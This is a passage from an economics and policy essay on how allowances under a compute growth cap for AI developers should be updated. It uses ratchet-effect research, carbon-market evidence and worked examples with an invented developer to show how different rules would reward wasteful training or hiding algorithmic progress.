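Subtracting this from the bonus leaves

b × r/(r + λ)

If λ is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the manager keeps 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, of the bonus, so a $60 bonus is worth $10 to the manager. A manager who needs $20 to make the extra effort worthwhile will not make it.

The table shows the share of the bonus that remains at other values.

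| Discount rate | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% | 33% |

The ratchet is strongest for people who care a lot about the future. A manager who expects to move to another factory next year effectively has a high discount rate, because somebody else will have to meet the higher target.

### Why an allowance reverses the effect

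A factory has to reach its target, so its manager wants a low one. An AI developer must stay within its allowance, so it wants a high one. If a regulator updates allowances in the way that planners updated targets, developers have a reason to use more:

next allowance = this allowance + λ × (use − this allowance)

This leaves out permitted growth to keep the arithmetic simple. A developer can't lawfully use more than its allowance, so under this rule it can only lose part of whatever it leaves unused. Many public offices spend their whole budget by the end of the year for a similar reason.

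Suppose λ is 0.5 and a developer uses one more unit this year but keeps its later use unchanged. Its later allowances rise by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. At a discount rate r of 10%, these additions are worth λ/(r + λ), or about 0.83 of a unit today.

If developers may sell spare allowance, this is an exact mirror image of the Soviet case. A developer that uses a unit gives up the money it could have got by selling it, but recovers 83% of that value through later allowances. It therefore bears only a sixth of the allowance's price, just as the factory manager kept only a sixth of the bonus. The price is supposed to make developers economize on compute, but the updating rule removes most of that pressure.

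The incentive can be stronger if developers are not allowed to sell allowances. Spare allowance then has no value this year, so a developer that uses it up pays only for the chips and electricity. Larkfield, the invented developer, was allowed 1.58 × 10^26 FLOP in the first year of its cap and needed only 1.2 × 10^26. Suppose the regulator applies the rule above with λ at 0.5 and then adds the permitted growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude.

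| Larkfield's use in the first year | Level from which growth is added | Allowance in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 × 10^26 | 1.58 × 10^26 | 2.51 × 10^26 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.39 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

If Larkfield leaves the rest unused, its second allowance will be about 12% smaller, and so will every later one, even if Larkfield uses each one in full. This is a loss of more than three months of permitted growth. At the earlier price of about $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, Larkfield could avoid the loss by spending about $53 million on needless computing, which a leading developer could easily afford.

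However, a developer that always wants more than its allowance will use all of it under any rule. The leading developers may be in this position. The ratchet would matter more to companies whose compute use would otherwise drop, such as one that is falling behind or one that needs a very large run only every second year.

Doubts about whether the cap will last also weaken the incentive. If a developer sees a one-in-three chance each year that the legislature will repeal the cap, the effect is the same as raising its discount rate from 10% to 65%. The later allowances from an extra unit are then worth 0.43 of a unit instead of 0.83.

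### When high use leads to a stricter cap

Developers would again have a reason to hold back if they expected the regulator to tighten the cap in response to high use. Suppose Larkfield believes that if it uses its whole allowance, the regulator will conclude that AI is advancing too fast and halve the permitted growth to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. Its second allowance would then be 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the 2.2 × 10^26 it would get by stopping at 1.2 × 10^26. Looking only one year ahead, Larkfield gains by holding back if it thinks the chance of this response is above about 59%. If it expects the lower rate to last, a smaller chance is enough.

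This reasoning holds only if Larkfield's own use affects the regulator's decision. If the regulator looks at the whole industry, one company's restraint may barely change the growth rate, but that company still loses part of its own allowance.

Regulators often tighten rules when companies show they can meet them. Freixas and colleagues draw a parallel with car emission limits, which the economist Dennis Yao had analysed. A carmaker that reveals a much cleaner engine may face a stricter standard in the next round. In *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, Gallier and Sturm (2020) designed an experiment around the related worry that people will contribute little to a common fund at first to avoid high obligations later.

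AI developers could face both incentives at once. An updating rule for compute would reward them for using a lot, and a regulator that tightened limits as models improved would penalize them for showing strong results. A developer would therefore benefit in both ways from a long, wasteful training run that produces an unimpressive model. A new algorithm that achieves the same result with less compute would hurt the developer, which would then have reason to keep it secret or delay using it.

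### Why a regulator's promise matters

The arithmetic above assumed everyone knows λ in advance. In most real cases, whoever sets the terms can change them after seeing the results. Economists have studied what happens when one side has private information and the other can't promise to ignore what it learns.

Freixas and colleagues model a planner and a factory over two periods. The factory is either efficient or inefficient, and only the factory knows which. In each period the planner offers a fixed payment and a bonus per unit, and the factory chooses its output. If high output in the first period reveals that the factory is efficient, the planner sets second-period terms that leave it no profit beyond the minimum it needs to take part. An efficient factory may therefore copy the output of an inefficient one. It gains by doing so if

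C < δ × G

C is the profit the firm gives up in the first period by producing too little. G is the profit it keeps in the second period because the planner still thinks it may be inefficient. δ (delta) is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period.

Efficient factories reveal themselves when C is high enough, and all of them hide their efficiency when it is low enough. In between, an efficient factory sometimes hides and sometimes doesn't, so the planner can't tell from low output whether a factory is inefficient. The planner can discourage hiding, usually by paying a higher bonus in the first period than would otherwise make sense. In some cases the planner does best by offering terms so poor that inefficient factories stop producing, because efficient factories then have no inefficient ones to imitate.

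Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project twice, where the firm's efficiency can lie anywhere within a range. They proved that no first-period contract can make every type of firm reveal its efficiency. A firm loses very little profit by moving slightly away from its best choice. If it imitates a firm that is less efficient by a small amount x, its first-period loss is roughly proportional to x², while its second-period gain is proportional to x. When x is small, x² is much smaller than x (for x = 0.01, it is 0.0001), so some imitation is always profitable.

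The result depends on the regulator's inability to make a binding promise. If it could commit at the start, its best plan in this model would be to offer the same contract in both periods, ignoring what it learned in the first. The firm would then have nothing to gain by hiding. Laffont and Tirole point out that one administration can't bind the next. Their example is electricity companies that cut their costs and then lose the benefit at the next price review.

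Freixas and colleagues add that long-term plans take a lot of work to write and that planners keep learning from other sources, which makes it hard to fix every future response in advance. A planner who could commit would never do worse by it, since the planner could always commit to the actions it would have taken anyway. A longer relationship does not solve the problem either. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri model a relationship that can continue indefinitely but uses only short-term contracts. If both sides are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be highly productive, the firm ends up offering one contract that does not separate productive workers from the rest.

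Under a compute cap, the developer's private information would include how much compute it needs, because the regulator sees only how much it used. In the Soviet case, an efficient factory imitates a weak one by producing little. A developer with modest needs would instead train more to protect its allowance, imitating a developer with large needs.

A credible fixed path would remove this motive, but an AI regulator would have strong reasons to depart from it. If a new model hacked into hospitals, few people would want the regulator to keep raising everyone's limit on the old schedule. There is also an economic case for some updating. Freixas and colleagues cite work by Bengt Holmström showing that, despite the ratchet effect, planners can do better with a revision rule than with fixed targets if they commit to the rule in advance.

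The regulator may only need to promise that a company's unused allowance will never count against that company. It could still tighten the cap for all developers after a dangerous event, and outsiders could easily check whether it had kept its promise.

### A food stand in the laboratory

Charness and colleagues tested the theory with 159 participants, recruited mainly from engineering and business schools in France. Some played firms that owned a food stand on a university campus, and others played talented workers who rented it. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up about two thirds of all workers in the main version. A firm could see how much its worker produced but not how talented the worker was.

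In the first stage, the rent was low for everyone. A talented worker earned 35 units by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing little. In the second stage, which counted for twice as much, the firm could charge a low rent or a high one. A talented worker could earn 70 units at the low rent but only 34 at the high rent.

A worker who revealed their talent and then paid the high rent earned 69 units (35 + 34), while one who hid it and then paid the low rent earned 92.5 (22.5 + 70).

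The participants first played five rounds with only one stage, in which workers gained nothing by hiding their talent. Talented workers chose high output 93% of the time. In the two-stage game, the figure fell to 38% in the first stage and rose to 95% in the second, when the firm could no longer use the information. The same people changed their behaviour, so confusion about the basic game can't explain the result. Workers had reason to hide their talent, because firms charged the high rent after 92% of high outputs and only 12% of low ones.

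Some workers did not foresee that high output would count against them later. Of the 14 talented workers in this version, four always chose high output and one chose almost at random, while the other nine rarely chose high output in the first stage. In an earlier experiment that Charness and colleagues describe, most participants revealed their ability even though it hurt them later. Another, with students and Chinese factory managers, did find a ratchet effect, but the players took time to learn. An AI developer has lawyers and economists to study the rules, so it would probably learn faster.

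Competition nearly eliminated the effect. When two firms competed for each worker, talented workers chose high output in the first stage every time, since they could leave a firm that raised the rent. When two workers competed for each firm, talented workers chose high output 88% of the time, because a worker who might not keep the stand had less reason to protect a low rent. A developer under a national cap can't choose another regulator without moving abroad, so it is closer to a worker in the version without competition.

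### Shops, schools and a drinks company

Field researchers can't observe effort directly, so they look for results that fall when good results would raise the next target. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found this among retail store managers. Managers with good sales in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth. Those who did were more likely to meet the next year's target, which depended on the current year's sales.

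Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, looked for the effect in North Carolina schools that received bonuses when pupils improved on their earlier scores. High scores this year make the next improvement harder, but if the pupils change schools, their new school faces the harder target. Macartney compared schools with different ranges of grades to separate the ratchet from other influences, and found that it lowered pupils' performance. An early estimate from North Carolina data put the possible gain from removing it at a small 4.6% of a standard deviation in fifth-grade scores.

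*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) reports a much larger effect among about 600 salespeople at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Roughly half of a salesperson's pay depended on sales relative to a monthly goal. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the company's sales units set these goals as they liked. Some raised them sharply after a good month, while others hardly raised them. The company then moved everyone to a single published formula, so some salespeople faced less ratcheting than before and others faced more.

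Bojilov and colleagues compared how sales changed in the two situations and found that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by an average of 19%. Sales fell about twice as much when ratcheting went from none to some as when it went from an average level to a high one. They estimate that removing ratcheting would raise sales by 34% to 39%, but they treat this as an upper limit because no company could credibly promise never to look at past sales.

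The new formula contains a strong ratchet. It sets each goal at the sum of 25% of last month's sales, 15% and 10% of sales in the two months before that, and 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. These weights add up to 100%, so an extra crate sold today raises later goals by one crate in total. Under this formula, sales slowed as salespeople approached and passed their goals. Daily sales were 12% lower once a salesperson had reached 90% of the monthly goal than when they were below 80%, 18% lower just after they met it, and 27% lower beyond 120%. The company paid no further bonus above 125%, so fear of a higher goal explains only part of the last drop.

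Other findings suggest that the ratchet effect is not universal. *The Ratchet Effect*, an analysis of nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, shows that tests used in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where none exists. A company may raise a target after a good year because it expects good conditions to continue, in which case the new target is higher but no harder to reach. The paper therefore examined whether managers found their targets more difficult after good results. Targets did rise, but there was no ratchet effect among senior managers. This casts some doubt on studies that rely only on the pattern of sales and targets, but less on the Chilean study, which uses a change in the rules, or on the laboratory experiment.

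Trust may explain some of the difference. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes research by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill on bank managers. Those who had already met their yearly targets kept working more steadily when they trusted their supervisors not to raise the next target by much. An informal promise can therefore help, but it depends on a relationship that a new AI regulator would not yet have.

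### What is known about allowances

These experiments and field studies all concern targets, so they do not measure how much a company would overuse to protect an allowance. The closest cases are those where past use earned a later benefit. Owners of idle clam boats went back to sea before regulators shared out quotas, and Chinese refrigerant producers kept supplies ample during their baseline years. Both responses were in the direction the reversed formula predicts, but they were attempts to gain from a one-time allocation, whereas a ratchet would reward high use repeatedly.

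The Linde plant in Indiana comes closer to a repeated ratchet, since it went through repeated cycles of heavy electricity use to keep its baseline high. But this earned Linde payments, not permission to use more electricity later.

The Chilean figure of 19% doesn't directly predict how much developers would overuse compute. A salesperson who holds back saves effort and loses only commission, while a developer that overuses compute has to pay for chips and electricity. That expense should make the response smaller unless later allowances are very valuable.

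A law-abiding developer under a cap can also raise its use only as far as its current allowance, whereas a Soviet factory had no comparable limit on underproduction. If regulators set every allowance at a level they consider safe, needless training stays within that level. The danger is greater if they have issued generous allowances, expecting companies to leave much of them unused.

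## How should the next allowance be calculated?

How much needless training a growth cap causes depends on the rule for updating it. The differences are easiest to see when one developer faces each rule in turn.

### Larkfield under six rules

Suppose a cap permits growth of 50% a year, or 0.18 orders of magnitude. Larkfield used 100 units of compute (one unit is 10^24 FLOP) in each of the three years before the cap began, so its first allowance is 150 units. It needs only 100 units that year, but 220 in the second year for a new model it plans.

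On a fixed path, the second allowance is 225 whatever Larkfield did in the first year. Larkfield uses 100 units in the first year and 220 in the second, and wastes nothing.

Now suppose each allowance is last year's use plus 50%. If Larkfield uses 100 units, it gets 150 the next year and has to shrink its new model, which needs 220, by about a third. To get 220, it must first use 220 / 1.5, or about 147. It needs only 100 of those units and uses the other 47 just to raise its next allowance. The second year's model is then the same size as on the fixed path, so the rule looks stricter but only adds computing in the first year.

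| Rule | Second allowance if Larkfield uses 100 | First-year use needed to get 220 | Units run only for the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | 225 | 100 | 0 |
| Last year's use plus 50% | 150 | 147 | 47 |
| Three-year average plus 50% | 150 | Out of reach | Up to 50 |
| Highest of the last three years plus 50% | 150 | 147 | 47 |
| Partial adjustment, halfway to actual use | 187.5 | 143 | 43 |
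| Fixed for five years, then reviewed | 225 | 100 | 0 at first |

Under partial adjustment, the regulator moves the old allowance halfway towards actual use before adding 50%. This halves the penalty for leaving compute unused, but Larkfield still has to run 43 needless units to reach 220, because each extra unit adds only 0.75 to the next allowance. Padding is less worthwhile than under the previous rule, since those 43 units gain Larkfield 32.5 units of allowance, whereas 47 gained it 70 before. If the regulator moved the allowance only a tenth of the way, Larkfield could get 217.5 units without padding, and would probably make the model slightly smaller instead.

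In this example, basing the allowance on the highest of the last three years gives the same result as basing it on last year's use, but the three-year rule better suits a developer that needs a very large run only every second year. If that developer used 150 units and then 50, its third allowance would be 225, compared with 75 under last year's use plus 50%. However, one padded run can raise the allowance for three years. The EU's carbon market used a more cautious version to set one-time baselines for its factories. Each plant's baseline was its median output in either 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was higher (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015, *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*), and one unusual year has little effect on a four-year median.

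A periodic review postpones the incentive to pad. If the regulator fixes the path for five years and then resets it based on use in the fifth, Larkfield has no reason to pad in the first four. But one extra unit in the fifth year raises the next five allowances by 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 units, a total of nearly 20. The regulator could hide which year will count by choosing it at random. An extra unit in any year would then add about four units to later allowances on average, which might be enough to make developers pad in all five years.

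Most American pollution markets gave large emitters allowances based on a historic baseline for up to thirty years, while governments in the EU's carbon market allocated allowances first for three years and then for five (Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats, 2005, *Impact of the Allowance Allocation on Prices and Efficiency*).

### How an average slows growth

"50% above the three-year average" sounds like a cap of 50% a year, but it permits steady growth of only about 23%. If a developer always uses its whole allowance and its use grows by a constant factor x, then

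x³ = 1.5 × (x² + x + 1) / 3

and x is about 1.234. The middle of the three averaged years lies two years before the year of the new allowance, so the permitted 50% covers about two years of growth instead of one.

Starting from three years at 100 units, allowances set 50% above the average of the previous three years would be 150, 175, 213, 269 and 328. A fixed path growing 50% a year would reach 759 in the fifth year. A regulator that wanted to keep the average and still permit steady 50% growth would have to set each allowance 113% above the average, and would then have to explain to the public why the rule for a 50% cap used that figure.

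An average also puts a developer that grows unevenly at a disadvantage. Under this rule, Larkfield can't reach 220 units in its second year even if it uses all 150 in its first, because its second allowance would be only 175. The extra 50 units also count in the next two averages, so Larkfield may still run some of them if it has large plans for later years.

### When an unprofitable run is worth doing

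Under the rule based on last year's use, each limit depends on what the developer did under the one before. Let u_t be use in year t, π_t(u_t) the profit from it, and δ the value today of a dollar earned next year. The developer chooses its use to maximize

π₁(u₁) + δπ₂(u₂) + δ²π₃(u₃) + …

while keeping u_t at or below (1 + g)u_(t−1) in every year. Economists give each limit a shadow value, the extra profit the developer could make if that limit rose by one unit. Call it μ_t, measured in the money of year t. The standard method adds a term to each year's profit for the limit on that year:

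π_t(u_t) + μ_t[(1 + g)u_(t−1) − u_t]

Use in year t appears in that year's term and in the next year's limit. Setting the effect of a small change in u_t to zero gives

μ_t = m_t + δ(1 + g)μ_(t+1)

where m_t is the marginal profit, the profit from the last unit used. In words, one more unit of room this year is worth the profit from using it, plus the value of the 1 + g units of room it creates next year.

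If Larkfield leaves part of this year's allowance unused, a larger allowance this year would be worth nothing to it, so μ_t is zero. The marginal profit must then equal −δ(1 + g)μ_(t+1), which is negative whenever next year's limit is tight. Larkfield therefore keeps computing at a loss until the loss on the last unit equals the value of the extra allowance that unit creates for next year.

At the price assumed earlier, $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, a needless unit costs $1.4 million. It creates 1.5 units of room next year, which are worth 1.35μ₂ today if δ is 0.9. Padding is therefore profitable when μ₂, the value of a unit of room next year, is more than about $1.04 million. If the new model earns $2 million, after costs, from each unit above 150, Larkfield spends $65 million on the 47 needless units and gains 70 units of room, worth $126 million in first-year money.

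The reward grows if the limits stay tight for longer. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

μ₁ = m₁ + 1.35m₂ + 1.82m₃ + 2.46m₄ + …

Each weight is larger than the one before because permitted growth of 50% more than offsets a discount of 10%. A profit of $1 million a unit would not justify padding for the second year alone, but it would if the limit were also tight in the third year. In Weitzman's factory, by contrast, the effect of one good year on later targets faded. Padding stops adding to later profits once the developer has more allowance than it can profitably use, or once the cap ends. A one-in-three chance of repeal each year would cut the multiplier from one year's weight to the next from 1.35 to 0.9, so later years would matter less than earlier ones.

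For the same reason, a long delay may not help. A regulator might base each allowance on use ten years earlier, hoping that developers would care little about an effect so far off. But to permit growth of 50% a year, the rule would have to multiply that earlier use by about 58. With δ at 0.9, an extra unit of use now would then be worth about 20 units of today's allowance to a developer that expected both itself and the cap to last ten years.

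### Cement made to keep allowances

Cement producers provide better evidence on allowances than the sales targets and schools studied in earlier research on ratchets. From 2013, a plant in the EU's carbon market lost half of its free allowances if its output in the previous year had fallen below 50% of its historical level. It lost three quarters if output had fallen below 25%, and all of them if output had fallen below 10%. Governments wanted to stop giving full allowances to plants that were barely running.

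Branger and colleagues describe a plant with a historical output of 1 million tonnes of clinker, the material ground to make cement. Demand is weak, so the plant would otherwise make 400,000 tonnes. By making 100,000 more, it reaches the 50% threshold and keeps allowances worth €2.9 million. The extra emissions use up allowances worth €640,000, so the plant profits from the extra production if making and disposing of the clinker loses it less than about €2.3 million.

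Many plants did this in 2012, the first year that counted. Branger and colleagues estimated how much clinker 246 plants would have produced without the rule, based on past output, national demand and the plants' characteristics. By that estimate, 50 plants in the countries where demand had collapsed would have fallen below the thresholds and had their allowances cut, but only 20 did. Producers across the EU made an estimated 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker, about 5% of total output, and in Greece the excess was 56%. The 95% confidence interval for the whole EU is wide, from 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes. But company executives confirmed the practice in interviews, and the number of plants just above the thresholds jumped in the hardest-hit countries.

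The cement producers exported some of the clinker, moved production between plants and put more clinker into their cement. An AI developer couldn't export a pointless training run, so padding its use would cost it more per unit. But the cement rule only let plants keep allowances they already had, while a growth cap based on past use would give a developer one and a half units of its next allowance for each unit it used.

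The thresholds made matters worse because a small increase in output could double a plant's allowances. A compute cap would have the same flaw if a developer lost its growth entitlement for using less than, say, 80% of its allowance. Larkfield would then run exactly 120 of its 150 units to keep its entitlement.

### What updating does to a carbon market

Economists had warned about such incentives before the EU's market opened. In the formula that Neuhoff and colleagues use, the real cost of emitting a tonne is

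c_t = p_t − uβp_(t+1)

Here p is the price of an allowance, u is the number of free allowances an emitter gets next period for each tonne it emits now, and β is the discount between periods. This has the same form as the condition for a growth cap, with u in place of 1 + g.

Before the market opened, emitting was free, so p_t was zero. Neuhoff and colleagues imagine a company in 2004 that sees a 50% chance of receiving 0.7 allowances in 2008 for each tonne it emits now. If it expects a price of €20 and discounts by 10% a year, its cost of emitting is about −€4.1 a tonne, which gives it the same incentive as if somebody paid it €4.1 for each tonne it emitted.

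Once a market is running, the effect depends on whether the total is fixed. *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Böhringer and Lange, 2005) examines this. An earlier version (Lange and Böhringer, 2003) uses a two-period model to distinguish a closed market, which sets its own price, from a small open one, which takes its price from outside.

Suppose allowances cost $10 under a fixed allocation, so companies make every cut that costs less than $10 a tonne. Governments then introduce an updating rule that returns half an allowance for each tonne emitted. Ignoring interest, emitting a tonne now costs $5 if the allowance price stays at $10. In an open market the price does stay at $10, and companies stop making the cuts that cost between $5 and $10. In a closed market they can't all do that, because the total number of allowances has not changed. The price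 rises to $20, and the returned half-allowance is worth $10. Emitting a tonne therefore costs $10 again, and companies make the same cuts as before.

Lange and Böhringer conclude that in an open market the best allocation must not depend on a company's own earlier decisions. In a closed market, it can combine an amount proportional to the company's earlier emissions with an amount the company can't influence, but it must not depend on earlier output.

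The closed-market result is reassuring, but it depends on conditions that may not hold. *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating* (Rosendahl, 2008) showed that the efficient outcome may be impossible if the cost of cutting emissions rises too quickly over time. An earlier version, *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating*, adds that if governments cap the price or let companies save allowances, companies no longer spread their cuts over time as they would under a fixed allocation. In its simulations, the allowance price was most likely several times the cost of the last cut, unless governments auctioned a large share of the allowances or gave that share out regardless of emissions. Neuhoff and colleagues also note that the closed-market result fails when industries trade with one another under different updating rules.

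Higher allowance prices do not necessarily enrich existing firms. *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, found that these firms' free allowances have the same total value whether or not governments update the base year. Updating shortens the time for which each past tonne counts, but it also raises the allowance price by exactly enough to offset this.

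Unlike a closed market, a growth cap on individual developers does not fix the industry's total. If every developer pads its record, every later limit rises and so does the total. A regulator could fix the total, divide it according to last year's use and let developers trade, so that a company that padded its record would take allowances from its rivals. But in a market growing by 50% a year, each unit used would bring a developer 1.5 units of allowance the next year. With δ at 0.9, the price of an allowance would have to fall by more than a quarter every year, or developers would always gain by using more. Rosendahl's problem would therefore arise even if the value of compute never rose.

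The European Commission tried to keep such incentives out of its own market. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) notes that the Commission discouraged governments from using formulas that would influence how companies complied, and that its guidelines prohibited governments from redistributing allowances within a period based on behaviour in that period. The later cement thresholds show that this principle was hard to maintain when idle plants were collecting free allowances.

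### Rewarding output instead of use

Another formula bases the next allowance on what a company produces. Under output-based allocation, which California uses, a plant receives

allowance = benchmark × recent output

The benchmark is a standard amount of emissions per tonne of product. The EU generally based its benchmarks on the cleanest 10% of plants in an industry, and its benchmark for clinker was 0.766 tonnes of CO2. A plant that makes a million tonnes of clinker would receive 766,000 allowances whether its kiln is clean or dirty, so it gets no extra allowances by polluting more per tonne.

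A firm gains by producing more because the extra allowances subsidize its output, and customers don't pay the full cost of the pollution. Many economists accept this subsidy when a carbon price might otherwise drive factories abroad, although Lange and Böhringer's closed-market result counts against it.

Branger and colleagues estimate that the thresholds cut free allowances for cement by 4%, and that an output-based rule would have cut them by 32%. That comparison assumes plants would have made no extra clinker under the output-based rule. Branger and colleagues based this assumption on interviews in which producers said they did not pass on the carbon price, but acknowledge that standard theory predicts otherwise.

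For AI, the nearest equivalent of a tonne of clinker might be a thousand words generated for customers. A regulator could grant a set amount of training compute for each unit of service. Developers would then gain no allowance from wasteful training, but they would have a reason to give their service away or to pay other companies to generate unread text with it. Choosing which product to benchmark is difficult even in cement. If the benchmark applies to clinker, producers lose an incentive to use less clinker in their cement, and if it applies to cement, they have a reason to buy clinker from somebody else. It also isn't obvious how much training a popular service should need, and popularity is a poor measure of whether a developer can safely train a larger model.

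### What a fixed path misses

A fixed path removes the incentive to pad, but it allows sudden jumps. Larkfield's use rises 120% in one year, from 100 units to 220, under a 50% cap. If it had stayed at 100 for five years, it could have jumped to 759. People who want a growth cap to prevent such jumps may find this hard to accept. The rule based on last year's use would reduce the jump, but partly by encouraging developers to train more in the meantime.

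A fixed path also makes no adjustment for better algorithms. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If the allowance grew by 50% a year, a developer that kept up with this progress could train each year's model with the equivalent of nine times the previous year's compute. To limit that effective growth to 50%, the regulator would have to cut the raw compute allowance by 75% a year.

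Other estimates would produce very different paths. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the older threefold estimate with its own range of 16 to 60. Just to offset sixtyfold progress, a law would have to cut raw compute by more than 98% a year. The higher range measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and it includes training after pretraining, so it doesn't show that the frontier moves that fast. Still, a law that based its path on any of these numbers could be badly wrong within a year.

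Capability growth can change speed too. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A legislature that set a compute path in early 2024 based on the old trend would have expected about half the progress that followed.

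And a fixed path preserves mistakes in the first baseline. If Larkfield's true baseline was 80 units, every allowance will be 25% too high.

Basing each developer's next allowance on its own compute use is a poor remedy for these problems. Compute use doesn't show whether a developer has found a better algorithm or built a dangerous model. This method also lowers an inflated allowance only if the developer leaves some of it unused, which is when the inflation matters least.

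Recalculating the path after an audit would correct the error more directly. The correction would not depend on later use, so the possibility of an audit would give nobody a reason to pad it.

### One factor for everyone

Algorithms and new evidence of danger affect the whole industry, so the regulator can respond to them without looking at any one company's use. It could give each developer a fixed path and multiply all the paths by the same number:

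allowance = F_t × B × (1 + g)^t

B is the developer's own audited baseline, and F_t is a factor the regulator revises for all developers. If F falls from 1 to 0.8 in the second year, Larkfield's allowance drops from 225 units to 180 and a larger rival's drops from 900 to 720. Larkfield's new model no longer fits within its allowance, but padding in the first year would not have helped.

The EU already scales allowances in this way. Branger and colleagues report that it added up the preliminary allocations for its factories, multiplied each one by 0.9427 in 2013, and then lowered the factor by 1.74% each year.

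Equal treatment also limits favouritism. Lifland and colleagues argue that a government can't use compute limits to punish a company it dislikes, because the limits apply equally to all frontier companies, whereas assessments of each company's risk leave room for bias. They would tighten their proposed risk limit if China regulates its developers and relax it if China speeds up.

The factor could also depend on progress in safety. Like Pachocki's common limits, a growth cap could keep every allowance constant until developers reached a safety milestone, then let growth resume.

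Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so each can influence the factor F more than a single company could in a market with thousands of factories. If five developers of equal size share the industry and F depends on total compute, a developer that changes its compute by 10% changes the total by 2%. Heavy use would lower F, so each developer would have a slight reason to use less compute, which is less worrying than a reason to inflate its use. A factor based on the strongest model would be easier to manipulate, because the leader could loosen everyone's limits by making its model look weak.

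Secrecy is harder to deal with. Larkfield has a reason to hide an algorithm that halves the compute a model needs, because reporting it may lower F for everyone. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused algorithmic progress can also leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers. A regulator would probably need auditors who could see research results, but even they might not recognise an important improvement before anyone had used it in a large run.

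Developers also need to know roughly how F will change, since they order chips years ahead. The regulator could publish in advance which findings would change F and by how much, and keep emergency powers for other cases. Developers who expect a cut might still rush slightly. Larkfield has 50 unused units in the first year, and if it hears that F will soon fall, it may start part of the next model's training early. That training would stay within its existing allowance and would not raise any later one.

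## Should the baseline belong to each developer or to the whole industry?

A common factor can tighten every allowance at once, but each developer still has its own baseline B and keeps the gain from raising it. A regulator could instead measure the whole industry's past use, measure only the leader's, or ignore past use.

If each developer has its own baseline, its allowance grows from its past use. If the whole industry shares one baseline, the regulator sets a single total and divides it among developers by a rule, such as equal parts or shares of past use. A third design ties the limit to the leader, so nobody may train a model more than a fixed percentage larger than the largest existing one. A fourth uses no historical baseline, and the regulator either gives every developer the same fixed limit or auctions the allowances.

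### What one more unit of past use earns

Suppose five developers, including Larkfield, each do one training run of 100 units in the baseline year (a unit is 10^24 FLOP). The cap permits growth g of 50%. If nobody pads its record, each developer may use 150 units the next year under any of the first three designs. The designs differ in what happens if Larkfield pads its record by running one more unit.

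Under an own baseline, Larkfield's allowance is 1 + g times its own past use, h. One more unit earns

1 + g = 1.5 units

Under an industry baseline that N developers share equally, the total is (1 + g)H, where H is the past use of all developers together. One more unit from Larkfield adds 1.5 units to the total, but Larkfield receives only a fifth of them:

(1 + g)/N = 1.5/5 = 0.3 units

The regulator could also fix the total, S, at 750 units whatever the developers do, and divide it by shares of past use. Larkfield then receives S × h/H. An extra unit raises h, but it also raises H, so every unit of past use earns slightly less, including the 100 that Larkfield already had. If s is Larkfield's share of past use, h/H, its net gain is

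(S/H) × (1 − s) = (750/500) × (1 − 0.2) = 1.2 units

| Design | Gain to Larkfield | Effect on each rival | Effect on the industry's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own baseline | 1.5 | none | +1.5 |
| Industry baseline, equal parts | 0.3 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Fixed total, shares of past use | 1.2 | −0.3 | none |
| Limit tied to the largest run | 1.5 | +1.5 | +7.5 |
| Uniform limit or auction of a fixed total | none | none | none |

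The effect on rivals matters because they may hear about a suspicious training run before the regulator does. Under a fixed total, each rival loses 0.3 units because of Larkfield's padding and so has a reason to report it, but under an equal split rivals gain from the padding and have a reason to keep quiet.

An industry baseline can also give each developer the same allowance as a baseline of its own. If the regulator sets the industry's total at 50% above past use and divides it among developers in proportion to their past use, Larkfield receives 50% more than its own past use. With H as the industry's past use, h as Larkfield's and g as the permitted growth, Larkfield's allowance is (1 + g)H × h/H = (1 + g)h.

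### Fixing the total does not end the race

At the prices used earlier, a needless unit of compute costs $1.4 million, and a unit of allowance is worth about $2 million to a developer with a new model to train. Padding by one unit then brings in $3 million if the developer has its own baseline and $2.4 million under a fixed total, both more than the unit costs. Under an equal split it brings in only $600,000, so Larkfield would not pad.

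Suppose all five developers pad their records under the fixed total. Each extra unit earns less as H grows, so they stop at about 171 units each, when one more would earn only 0.7 units of allowance, worth $1.4 million. By then each has spent $100 million on 71 needless units. Their shares are still equal, so each receives 150 units, the same as if nobody had padded. The owners of idle clam boats competed in the same way for shares of a capped harvest.

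Small developers gain the most from each unit they add. A developer with 5% of past use gains 1.43 units, while one with 40% gains 0.9, because the added unit dilutes more of the larger developer's own record.

There is still a good case for a fixed total if the regulator mainly worries about how much computing the whole industry does. Developers can waste money competing for shares of the total, but they can't loosen the overall cap. An early control date would prevent that waste, and rivals would have a reason to expose any false reports it doesn't stop.

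### A limit tied to the leader

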